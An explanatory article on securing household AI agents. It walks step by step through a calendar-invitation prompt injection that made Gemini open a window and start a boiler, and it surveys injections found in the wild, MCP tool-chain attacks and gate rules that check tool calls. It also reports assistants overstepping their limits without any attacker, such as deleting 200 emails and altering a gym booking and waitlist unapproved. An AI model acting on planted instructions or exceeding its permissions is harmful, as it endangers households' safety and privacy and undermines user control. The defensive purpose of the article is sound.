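# Checking, logging and containing AI agents in the home

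## How AI agents run a home and how a planted instruction takes control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a home, the tools may be a mailbox, a calendar, a shopping account, the heating or the front door lock. Homes increasingly run several agents that pass text to one another. If an agent reads mail, a stranger can send a message containing a sentence that the agent treats as an order. Securing such a home means checking each action before it runs, recording attempts to plant such instructions, and isolating a misled agent from everything else in the house.

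### Agents, tools and the hub

A language model on its own only produces text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent" when the model decides which tools to call and the program acts on the results. Each decision is a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments, such as "set temperature" with the arguments "living room" and "20 degrees". Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next step, including its standing instructions, the user's words and the results of earlier tool calls.

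Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools offered by other programs. Those programs often belong to someone else. When a household connects its shopping agent to a supermarket's MCP tools, the supermarket wrote both the tools and their descriptions and can later change them.

Household devices usually answer to a hub, the computer or service through which the home controls them. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used Home Assistant, which they describe as the de facto open-source standard. An agent can reach it through two interfaces. Assist accepts a limited set of requests about devices the owner has chosen to expose, and it excludes all administrative work. A general web interface manages devices, automations and connections to other products. Terrazas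 and Cotilla-Sanchez chose the general interface to give their agents more freedom. A household faces the same choice, and the general interface is also more useful to an attacker.

In larger assistants, a planner agent, also called an orchestrator, splits each request into tasks and hands each task to a specialist agent that has the tools for one area. Google's Gemini assistants follow this pattern, and so does the *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), a research system that schedules household appliances. An example household has four agents: a planner, a mail-and-calendar agent, a device agent and a shopping agent. The device agent has access to the lights, a boiler, a powered window, a camera and the front-door lock.

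### One harmless request

Someone in the kitchen says, "What is on today, and warm the house." A speech recogniser turns this into text for the planner, which finds two tasks in it. The planner passes the question about the day to the mail-and-calendar agent. That agent makes a tool call to the calendar service, gets back titles, times and places, and returns a short list to the planner: a parents' meeting at half past eight and the dentist at two.

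Next, the planner sends the device agent a request to warm the house. The device agent makes one tool call to the hub to read the indoor temperature, which is 17 degrees, and another to set the living-room thermostat to 20. The hub converts the second call into a radio or network message that the boiler's controller can process. The boiler fires, the hub returns the new setting, and the planner combines both results into one spoken reply.

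The exchange took one spoken sentence and three tool calls. But the person in the kitchen supplied only part of the text that the planner worked from. The planner's context contained both the request for heat and the title of the two o'clock appointment, which the dentist's receptionist had written.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, sound or imagery that a model reads as content but follows as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker has access to the model's input and writes a prompt to override the system's own instructions (*OMNI-LEAK*, 2026). A teenager who tells the device agent that the night-time heating limit no longer applies is attempting one. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and the attacker never speaks to the assistant. Instead, the attacker hides the instruction in something the assistant will read on the user's behalf,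 such as an email, document or calendar invite (Google, 2025).

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the practice of combining the developer's instructions and other people's data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. The model receives the dentist's appointment and the request for heat as the same kind of text.

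Defences against direct injection do little to stop planted instructions. The home energy system mentioned above screens for malicious users before their requests reach the model, which is sensible and also saves money on model calls. A calendar title bypasses that screening because the household's own agent fetches it later. Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that someone outside the household could have written or changed, which includes most of a mailbox. An agent is compromised when an attacker or corrupted data is steering its choices.

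### The calendar invitations of 2025

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the best-documented attack of this kind on a home. The researchers attacked three Google products that ran on Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They used the versions available to the public, but only with their own accounts and in their own homes. The attacker needs the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop, but no training in machine learning. The attacker puts the instruction in the title or subject line of an invitation, email or document, then sends or shares it with the victim.

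A Google Calendar setting determines whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues suppose that most people keep the default, and they point out that invitations from a spouse, a colleague or a former friend get past the known-sender filter anyway.

The study sorts 14 attack scenarios into five threat classes.

| Threat class | Scenarios | Evidence in the study |
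|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech; spam; phishing | Experiments for speech and spam; phishing argued from the spam result |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | An earlier demonstration by another researcher |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Experiments |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening a window; switching on a boiler; switching on lights | Experiments |
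| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming the user's video over Zoom; stealing meeting titles; stealing email subjects; a self-spreading worm | Experiments for all but the worm, which extends the email theft by argument |

Short-term poisoning lasts for one conversation, while long-term poisoning writes to the assistant's saved memory and returns in later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that reads the planted text also does the damage with its own tools. For example, the calendar agent reads an event title and deletes a meeting. In agent invocation, the planted text triggers a different agent with different capabilities. App invocation extends the attack to other programs on the phone, and it worked only on Android.

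Eleven of the fourteen scenarios rest on the researchers' own experiments, though those eleven vary widely. To steal meeting titles, for example, the researchers sent two invitations. The text in the first made the assistant write a web address with the day's events appended. The text in the second made it open that address when the user said thanks, and a server that logged incoming requests then recorded the titles of six meetings. The study rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high to critical risk.

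The attacks on the window and the boiler show the method most clearly. The planted event title began with an imitation of the marker that closes a list of events, so that the text after it would not look like part of an event. That text contained a false statement that the user had given the assistant a new role, an order to wait, the device command, and a few polite words that would trigger it.

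1. The attacker sent the invitation, and the event landed in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. The planner started the calendar agent, as it should.
3. The calendar agent fetched the events and returned them, planted title included.
4. The title entered the planner's context, with its order to wait for a word such as "thanks".
5. The victim thanked the assistant. The planner started the Google Home agent, which controls household devices, and passed it the command.
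6. The window opened. With a different title, the boiler came on.

### Why separate agents did not prevent it

Google had anticipated some of this. In the Gemini assistants, each specialist agent had a context that no other agent could see. Only the planner could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent. A designer might reasonably conclude from this separation that a bad calendar entry could at worst damage the calendar.

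Both restrictions held during the attack. The calendar agent never saw the device agent's context and never started it. It only returned its output to the planner, as the design required. The planner needs that output to read out the events, but this time the output also brought the planted text into the planner's context. Because the planner is the one component with the authority to start every other agent, the attacker could use the device agent's powers without direct access to that agent.

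The delay between the planted instruction and the device command also makes the attack harder to detect. Nassi and colleagues call this technique delayed invocation. A check that runs while the assistant is reading the calendar finds a calendar request and a list of events, which look normal. The device command comes a turn later, when the newest item in the conversation is the user's own "thanks", so a check that looked only at that turn would find no outside data. To connect the two, the system has to keep a record that the planner read a stranger's words earlier and still has them in its context.

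The study's recommended defences include private contexts for agents and a ban on agents starting one another, although Gemini already had both, as the same paper explains. They are worth having, since without them the attacker would not even need to wait. But the weakness was in the planner, and a different recommendation addresses it by restricting what the assistant may start after a tool has brought in outside data.

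### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare. In a statement printed in the paper, Google describes wider use of confirmation prompts before sensitive operations such as device control, better detection and removal of suspicious links, and a content classifier, a model that filters out malicious instructions. Google says it tested the changes by rerunning the original prompts with many variations. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had switched on a boiler. The fixes were in place by the time the researchers presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

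The changes Google made after the earlier attack did not close the route for good. In January 2026 the security company Miggo published another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes an instruction in the invitation's description field that could get around the calendar's privacy controls and extract meeting data. Android Authority reported that, according to Miggo's head of research, the method worked despite Google's changes. Google then added further protections. The second attack shows that outside text in a calendar could still steer the assistant a year after the first report, but it took data and moved no devices, so it does not show that the window would open again. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach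 to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### How a home differs from an office

Most research on agent security is about agents used in offices or by programmers. A home perhaps holds fewer secrets, but an agent's mistakes there can have physical consequences. If an agent opens a window and a burglar gets in, closing the window afterwards doesn't undo the burglary. A mistake with the boiler can also be more serious than it sounds because, as Nassi and colleagues observe, a family that is away may not notice for hours or days.

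An office also has someone whose job is to set permissions and read the logs. At home, that job falls to whoever installed the hub, if anyone. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez describe troubleshooting in an open-source smart home as clicking through device screens and deciphering error logs, and say that people without technical training often abandon the system. Households will probably not keep up a protection that needs weekly attention.

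It can also be unclear who the user of a home agent is. An office account has one owner and a contract, but a home has several occupants, some of them children, along with guests, cleaners and former partners who may still have a login. Attackers in the study of Gemini include a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is, and a former friend who wants to get into the apartment. A rule to "obey the household" doesn't specify which member to obey, and the microphone picks up visitors' voices as well as residents'.

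Microphones and cameras expose an agent to more kinds of untrusted content. A microphone can pick up speech from a television, and a camera can capture a poster or screen for a model that reads images. Researchers had encoded instructions in pictures and audio recordings before the calendar study, and *PromptShield Home* (2026) is about defending smart-home agents against injections from their surroundings.

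The last difference is hardware. A household that wants to keep its data at home has to run the model on a small computer, and capable models are large. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tried to run open models of 27 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on their own machine, but it ran out of memory and they turned to a hosting service. Smaller models fit, but in experiments by Khodayari and colleagues they followed injected text most often. Cheap, poorly secured connected devices are another weakness. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across such devices, according to *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026).

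### Injection outside the laboratory

Researchers can make these attacks work. How often anybody else tries is a separate question, and until 2026 the answers were mostly anecdotes.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public web archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Site operators wrote most of them to keep AI systems away from their content, detect automated visitors or improve their own reputations. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers.

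The same team tested whether such text has any effect by running 5,200 trials on 13 models that had to summarise web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Where the page kept its structural markings, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low, but summarising is an easy test, and a household's agent may read hundreds of messages a week.

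Google published a similar sweep in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to win favour in AI search results, and attempts by site owners to turn AI readers away. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google judged most of these crude. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's results and those of the security firm Forcepoint, whose monitoring also flagged real injections on public websites. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals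 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Data from public web pages may be a poor guide to the risk from calendars and email, because crawlers don't see private invitations or messages. Job applications offer a hint. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. An invitation to a particular household is more like a résumé than a web page, because it goes to a chosen reader from someone who may have a motive and can reasonably guess that an AI system will read it first. The 2026 paper also measured AI-directed hidden text on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that much of it came from project owners directing their own agents. Hidden instructions are therefore not always hostile, which will complicate any attempt to block them all.

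Planted instructions can also come from a company the user already deals with. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer found that the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider, was returning error messages addressed to his AI agent, with requests for his login name, his network address and the agent's own operating instructions. The company called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer had checked the server's certificate, which verifies the server's identity, and it was valid, but a valid certificate shows only where a message came from. A home depends on many such services because device makers often route commands through their own servers.

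In the broadest evidence on actual harm, prompt injections account for few of the harmful incidents. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents with AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and studied the 199 that they could verify and that met their criteria. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 had done harm in the real world. Only 2 of those were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

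The catalogue is limited by its reliance on public reports, because an agent that deletes a company's database attracts more notice than one that quietly forwards a meeting list. Its ten settings include personal assistants but not the home. Language models did most of the labelling, but when another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents, it agreed in 66 of them on whether an attacker was present. Even if many injections went unreported, ordinary error accounts for a large share of the damage so far. In one case, a personal assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its context to save space, and it then deleted more than 200 emails. A filter for planted text would not have prevented this, because there was no planted text.

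## Listing agents, devices and inputs, and ranking the possible harm

The assistant that deleted 200 emails was not under attack, while the one that opened a window was, but both had permission to do what they did. A household can't predict every planted sentence or mistake, but it can find out what its agents are able to do. It has to do this before it writes any rules, because it can't write a rule for an input it has forgotten.

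### Making the list

1. List every agent, including any that came with a phone, speaker or television. Next to each, note its tools and its credentials, which are the passwords, saved logins and access tokens that let it act on an account.
2. List every device and, separately, each thing the device can do. Opening a window and closing it carry different risks.
3. List every source of untrusted content and the agent that reads it.
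4. Draw a line from each source, through every agent that passes its text along, to each device at the far end.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an agent's tools into three types. Trusted retrieval tools fetch data that the system's owner fully controls, untrusted retrieval tools fetch data that outsiders can influence, and action tools have effects in the outside world. Reading email counts as untrusted retrieval, even though the mailbox belongs to the user. An agent that has both untrusted retrieval tools and action tools deserves attention first.

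A tool's name may not show which devices it can control. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a sample smart-home agent with six tools, including one that unlocks a door and a general one that sets a device's state. The general tool might dim a lamp or switch off a carbon monoxide detector, so the list has to name the devices it can control. In Home Assistant, that list is longer for an agent that uses the general interface than for one that uses Assist.

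The same paper's examples of harmful requests include harassing a former partner through access that was never withdrawn, and using a tenant's smart controls to extort rent. Neither needs a planted instruction, since the person has a valid login. The list of credentials should therefore include everyone who still has a login. *AegisMCP* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for homes run through MCP, also counts camera snapshots, configuration files and the tool catalogue as things to protect. An attacker who gets a malicious tool provider into that catalogue can use that provider repeatedly.

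The example household's list looks like this:

| Agent | What it can do | Credentials | Untrusted content it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Start the other three agents | Household profile and saved memory | Television speech and visitors' voices |
| Mail-and-calendar agent | Read and send mail; read, add and delete events | Mail account login | Messages, attachments, invitations |
| Device agent | Switch lights; set the boiler; move the window; view and stream the camera; lock and unlock the front door | Hub access token | Anything in the camera's view; status and error messages from device makers |
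| Shopping agent | Search shops; place orders | Shop login with a saved card | Product pages, reviews, the shop's tool descriptions |

The agents take input from six sources: sound in the room, mail, the calendar, shop text, the camera's view and messages from device makers. Each source can lead to any of the five devices, which gives 30 paths. Twenty pass through the planner, which receives the other agents' results and can start the device agent. The other ten run from the camera's view or a device maker's message straight to the device agent, so checking only the planner would miss them. An agent's reach is the set of devices, data and other agents it can affect if compromised. The planner's reach here is the whole house, although it has no login for any device.

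Attack paths can also run through tools. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of the 27,123 flaws their scanner reported, 31% were chains in which one tool prepares something that another then uses. In one example, a tool for running commands rejects any command containing a forbidden word. An attacker uses a neighbouring tool to write the forbidden command to a file, then has the first tool run the file.

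The researchers tested 20 of the reported chains by hand and reproduced 19. The last tool did not produce the effect by itself in any of the 19. The 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The scan also covered only chains within a single server, and a home may connect several. In the example household, a device agent that is not allowed to open the window at night might still be able to write a schedule that opens it at three in the morning. Schedules, automations and saved notes therefore belong on the drawing too.

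### Scoring the harm

Thirty paths are too many to deal with at once. To rank the threats, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars. The original method rates possible harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) on four levels, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). In the Gemini study, the researchers kept the categories, expanded the scale to five levels and redefined them for someone using an assistant at home.

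| Impact | Financial loss | Operational effect | Safety effect | Privacy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | None | None | None |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to undo | Slight effect on mental health | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to undo | Marked effect on mental health, or a trivial physical one | Attacker learns the user's neighbourhood or town |
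| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to undo | Physical effect that could lead to worse, such as a burglary | Important data leaks, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Threat to life | Emails, passwords or live video leak |

Each threat is rated for safety, privacy, money and daily operations, and its impact is the worst of the four ratings. Opening the window is severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the occupants, so its impact is critical. Starting the boiler is moderate for safety and minor for money and daily operations, so its impact is moderate.

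Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A mean of at least 2.4 is "very likely", 1.8 to 2.4 "likely", 1.2 to 1.8 "moderately likely", 0.6 to 1.2 "unlikely", and anything lower "very unlikely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The first column of numbers below gives the scores for the calendar attack as the researchers carried it out. The next shows the scores if the household must confirm the action, and the last gives the researchers' own estimate for an assistant with five defences in place.

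| Factor | Calendar attack | Confirmation required | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5, very likely | 2.17, likely | 1.17, unlikely |
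| Risk: opening the window | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Risk: starting the boiler | High | High | Low |

Under this scoring, requiring a confirmation hardly helps, since it lowers the window's risk rating by one step and leaves the boiler's unchanged. Scoring the confirmation at 0 also overstates its benefit, because the study reserves that score for attacks that need a lot from the victim, such as typing in personal details.

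But the small change reflects the formula more than the value of confirmations. Each factor has a sixth of the weight, so changing one factor can lower the mean by at most 0.5, and the mean can't represent a defence that stops an attack outright. It would be 2.17 whether the household refused every suspicious request, so that the attack never succeeded, or approved everything, which would make the confirmation worthless.

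The five defences in the last column are private contexts for agents, simple checks on inputs and outputs, a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, a ban on starting agents after outside data has come in, and a limit on chains of tool calls. Nassi and colleagues did not attack an assistant that had all five, but they reasoned that doing so would take a cluster of specialised processors, advanced AI skills, inside knowledge of the defences and several months.

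Their estimate also has almost no margin, because the mean of 1.17 is just below the boundary of 1.2. If one factor were one point easier, for example because preparation took weeks instead of months, the mean would be 1.33 and the window would be rated high again. Adding a confirmation to the five defences is more useful than using it alone. It lowers the mean to 0.83, so the rating stays at "unlikely" even if the estimate is two points too optimistic.

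The study's estimate may be too optimistic. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the security company, which employs one of the study's authors, used phone notifications to reach windows, boiler and lights again despite Google's new defences. Google's updates stopped the method in November 2025. Google's defences weren't identical to the five in the study, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it does add phone notifications to the sources a household should list.

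### What the ratings leave out

The researchers rated the risk in each of the 14 scenarios. Four were critical (live video, the window, stolen emails and the worm), two very high (stolen meeting titles and phishing), four high (abusive speech, the boiler, the lights and the user's location), three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or above as 73%, although ten of 14 is 71%. The higher figure probably comes from counting live video twice, since it has two columns in the paper's table. With the five defences in place, the researchers rated no risk above medium.

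Neither percentage is the probability that something will happen to a household, because the researchers chose the scenarios and "very likely" describes how easy an attack is for someone who wants to carry it out. We don't know how many people want to. Thirteen of the fourteen scenarios have the same likelihood rating, so the ranking is in effect by impact.

The impact ratings are coarse as well. Turning on a lamp and starting a boiler are both rated high, although few people would worry equally about both. The worst-of-four rule also ignores everything below the maximum, so opening the window would score the same even if burglary were not a concern.

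The study's bigger omission is harm without an attacker, since laptops, skills and preparation time have no bearing on an agent's own mistakes. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cybersecurity, drew attention to an assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this and the agent could not reverse it. The study rates a calendar change as minor because the user can undo it easily. That reasoning fails when nobody can undo the change or nobody notices it in time.

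### Four classes of action

A household can use the scores as a first ranking, then ask whether each action can be undone and whether its damage can be capped with a number. The answers sort actions into four classes: those an agent may run freely, those it may run within fixed limits, those it must ask about first, and those that are never available to it. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the classes, since a model that an attacker is steering can't be trusted to keep to them.

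For the example household, the result might be:

| Action | Worst impact | Risk without protection | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch lights | Moderate | High | Run freely |
| Set the heating | Moderate | High | Run within limits: 16 to 21 degrees |
| Order groceries | Moderate | High | Run within limits: $90 a week, home address only |
| Delete calendar events | Minor | Medium | Ask first |
| Open the window | Critical | Critical | Ask first |
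| Stream the camera outside the home | Critical | Critical | Never by agent |
| Unlock the front door | Critical | Critical | Never by agent |

The study did not score groceries or the door, so those two rows apply its scales to a card that could lose several hundred dollars and to an entrance at least as useful to a burglar as a window. The grocery limit reduces the harm an attack can do, which a confirmation can't. The attack is just as easy, but the most an attacker can spend in a week falls below $100, so the impact becomes minor and the risk medium. The limit has to cover the week as well as each order, or an attacker could place ten orders.

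Opening the window is also a protected action, which means it must never result from untrusted or corrupted input. The household may ask for fresh air and confirm the request, but a calendar title must not trigger it. People can still unlock the door with a key, a keypad or the lock's own app. A household that needs to let in a carer remotely could move unlocking to "ask first", but would then depend on whoever answers the prompt. Switching off a carbon monoxide detector belongs in the last class in every home.

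People seem to want some of these distinctions. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often asked for explicit confirmation before a drawer closed or the furniture moved. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. Closing a powered window might need confirmation for the same reason as closing a drawer, even though a closed window keeps burglars out.

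New devices can start in a strict class and move to a looser one after some weeks without problems. ASD (2026) similarly advises organisations to introduce agents step by step and restrict them to low-risk tasks.

### When blocking is the danger

A fall alarm that does nothing is unsafe, but all of this assumes that doing nothing is safe. *PromptShield Home* tested 17 acted video clips. Fourteen called for no action and three called for action, including one real fall. A rule that always blocks action would be 82% accurate but would miss the fall. All nine configurations that used AI models to interpret the scene also missed it, either blocking the alert or stopping to ask. The baseline of conventional detectors raised the alarm, but it also acted on all 14 clips that called for no action.

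One fall can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers worked out the detectors' responses on paper instead of running real detectors. Still, the result counts against part of their proposal, which is to let a motion sensor detect the fall and have a model filter out false alarms. The models they tested would have dismissed the real fall as a false alarm. It would be safer to connect the sensor directly to the alarm and give no agent the power to cancel it. An agent could ask "Are you all right?" while a timer runs, and the alarm would go off if nobody answered. A window, by contrast, should stay shut if nobody answers.

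Heating needs a similar fallback. If a cloud service fails in winter, or the household has shut off a misbehaving device agent, the boiler's own thermostat should still keep the pipes from freezing. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez wrote 50 tests of how agents respond to failures, with categories for cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life.

The front door is the hardest case, because its lock must stop burglars without trapping people inside during a fire. A handle that always opens the door from inside, without power or software, removes most of the conflict. The household can then forbid every agent to unlock the door, because people can get out without an agent's help. If someone in the home can't work the handle, a smoke detector connected directly to the lock could release it. The lock should respond only to the detector's own signal, not to the sound of an alarm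 picked up by a microphone, which could come from a film on television.

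## Checking a tool call against fixed rules before it runs

The four classes of action protect a house only if software enforces them on every tool call. This is the job of a gate, an ordinary program that runs between the agents and their tools. It compares each call with written rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it until a resident confirms. In the example household, the device agent has the hub's access token, so it could bypass the gate. The household should move that token to the gate, along with the mail and shop logins, so that no agent can reach a tool except through the gate.

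Writing the rules into the agent's instructions takes a minute and no programming, but the rules can then be overridden or lost. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a text file of behavioural limits that the program adds to the model's instructions at every step. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, calls this a soft constraint because a well-made injection can override it, and recommends hard-coded checks where the agent calls its tools. A limit can also be lost without an attacker, as happened with the assistant that deleted 200 emails. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that an agent may attempt anything, and puts enforcement entirely outside it.

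### Seven checks in order

1. Confirm which agent is calling. A compromised mail agent can produce text that claims to come from the device agent, so a name in the message proves nothing. Ge proposes short-lived tokens that cover only an agent's current subtask, and signatures on the data agents exchange. The program around the model should handle both. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the tokens never enter the model's context, so injected text can't make the model reveal one.
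2. Check the format. The tool's definition lists its arguments and their types, and the gate rejects a temperature of "warm". A model usually produces the right form, but the later checks depend on it every time. The rules need the same check. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a system that generates rules for agents, found a rule with a misnamed argument, which left the real argument without any limit.
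3. Look the tool up in the agent's list of permitted tools, and block the call if it isn't there. An injection can steer a model to any tool it has been offered, but it can't add an entry to a list held elsewhere.
4. Bound the arguments. Software compares 35 degrees with a limit of 21 correctly every time, while a model under pressure from a planted sentence may not. This works best with narrow tools, since a general one needs separate limits for every device it controls.
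5. Check the device's state, the time and who is at home. The gate should read these from the hub, a clock and the sensors. An agent's account of them may come from a planted message. If the occupancy sensor is offline, the window stays shut.
6. Limit the rate. A model has no dependable count of last week's orders, especially after it has condensed its context. *Agenra* (2026), a rule language with quotas, counts an attempt even when its outcome is unknown. That suits shopping, since an order that timed out may still have gone through.
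7. Check again at the moment of execution. A call may wait several minutes for a resident to answer, and by then everyone may have left the house. The model finished its part when it produced the call, so only the gate can catch the change.

A gate can stop every attack by refusing too much. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* includes a test of three models with 3,750 attack trials and 750 harmless ones. Attackers succeeded in 18.5% of trials with no defence and in none under full enforcement. But full enforcement also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action, whether it came from a user or a tool, so a household would probably switch off such a gate.

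### A policy for the example household

The household's rules, written so that a resident can read them, might be:

```
Block every call that no rule below permits.

1. No agent may unlock the front door, send camera video outside
   the home, switch off a smoke or carbon monoxide detector, or
   write a schedule in the hub.
2. The device agent may read sensors and device settings.
3. The device agent may switch lights, up to 60 times an hour.
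4. The device agent may set the living-room thermostat to
   16-21 degrees, up to 4 times an hour.
5. The device agent may open the living-room window by up to 10 cm
   if someone is at home, the time is between 07:00 and 22:00, and
   a resident confirms within 5 minutes. It may close the window
   at any time if a resident confirms.
6. The mail-and-calendar agent may read mail, read and add events,
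   and send mail to people in the household's address book.
   It may delete an event if a resident confirms.
7. The shopping agent may search shops and order groceries to the
   home address, up to $90 in any seven days.
8. The planner may start the other three agents.
```

Rule 1 bans the agent from setting schedules because the hub runs them without a new tool call for the gate to check. Residents can still set schedules in the hub's own app. *AGATE* (2026) notes more generally that a check on tool calls covers the proposed call but can miss effects produced by other programs and remote services.

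For the morning request for heat, the device agent calls the thermostat tool with "living room" and "20". The signature is the device agent's, the arguments have the right form, and rule 4 permits the tool. The value is within the limits, the thermostat is online, and this is the first change in the past hour. Nothing has changed since the gate began checking, so it allows the call and sends the command to the hub.

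Suppose an email about a plumber's visit leads the device agent to try to unlock the front door with a general tool that can set any device's state. No rule permits that tool, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error. The agent tries again with the lock's own tool, and rule 1 blocks that call too. Even without rule 1, this call would fail, because the gate blocks any call without a permission. Rule 1 becomes necessary when somebody later adds a broad rule such as "the device agent may control everything in the hall" and forgets about the lock.

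At a quarter past ten, with someone at home, the device agent asks to open the window by 10 cm. The call passes every check except confirmation, so the gate holds it and sends a prompt to a resident's phone. The request might have come from a person who wants fresh air or from an instruction planted in a calendar title. The gate would respond the same way to both because the calls would be identical. To tell them apart, it would need information about where the command came from.

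### Hand-written rules

Two published rule languages show how a policy like this can be written for software to check. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) builds each rule from an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else. The software applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. Rule 4's temperature limit translates directly into this format, but Rule 5's occupancy condition doesn't, because Progent's conditions cover only what is in the call.

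AgentSpec rules can include such conditions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, when an agent tries to pour a liquid, a rule might check whether the target is something that shouldn't get wet and, if so, stop the action. A call that triggers no rule goes ahead. This makes AgentSpec easier to add to a working system than Progent, but it also lets through hazards that the rule writer forgot, which Progent would block.

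The AgentSpec tests included a robot agent doing household tasks. Without rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in each of nine hazard categories, such as fire, electric shock and breakage, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took about a millisecond, while an average run took nearly ten seconds. But the researchers based the rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so these results are evidence only that rules stop hazards their writer has anticipated.

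A gate can enforce only the rules someone has written. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into fixed gates, which stopped nearly all the injected actions in a standard benchmark. But in one case the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, because the policy didn't forbid it. In others, injected payments went to payees the user already knew. The household's rule 7 has the same kind of gap, since it wouldn't stop an attacker from spending $90 on the wrong groceries if they were delivered to the right address.

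Hand-written rules also need upkeep. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews an earlier version of Progent and describes writing its policies by hand as error-prone, although the software includes tools that check for mistakes. At home, someone has to add a rule for each new device and remember to change the grocery limit when guests stay.

### Rules generated for each request

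A language model can instead write new rules for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one such system, Conseca. Before the agent starts work, a separate model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, such as the user's name and known email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions that an attacker plants there can't reach it. The model writes limits for each tool, with a reason a person can read, and ordinary code then enforces the limits.

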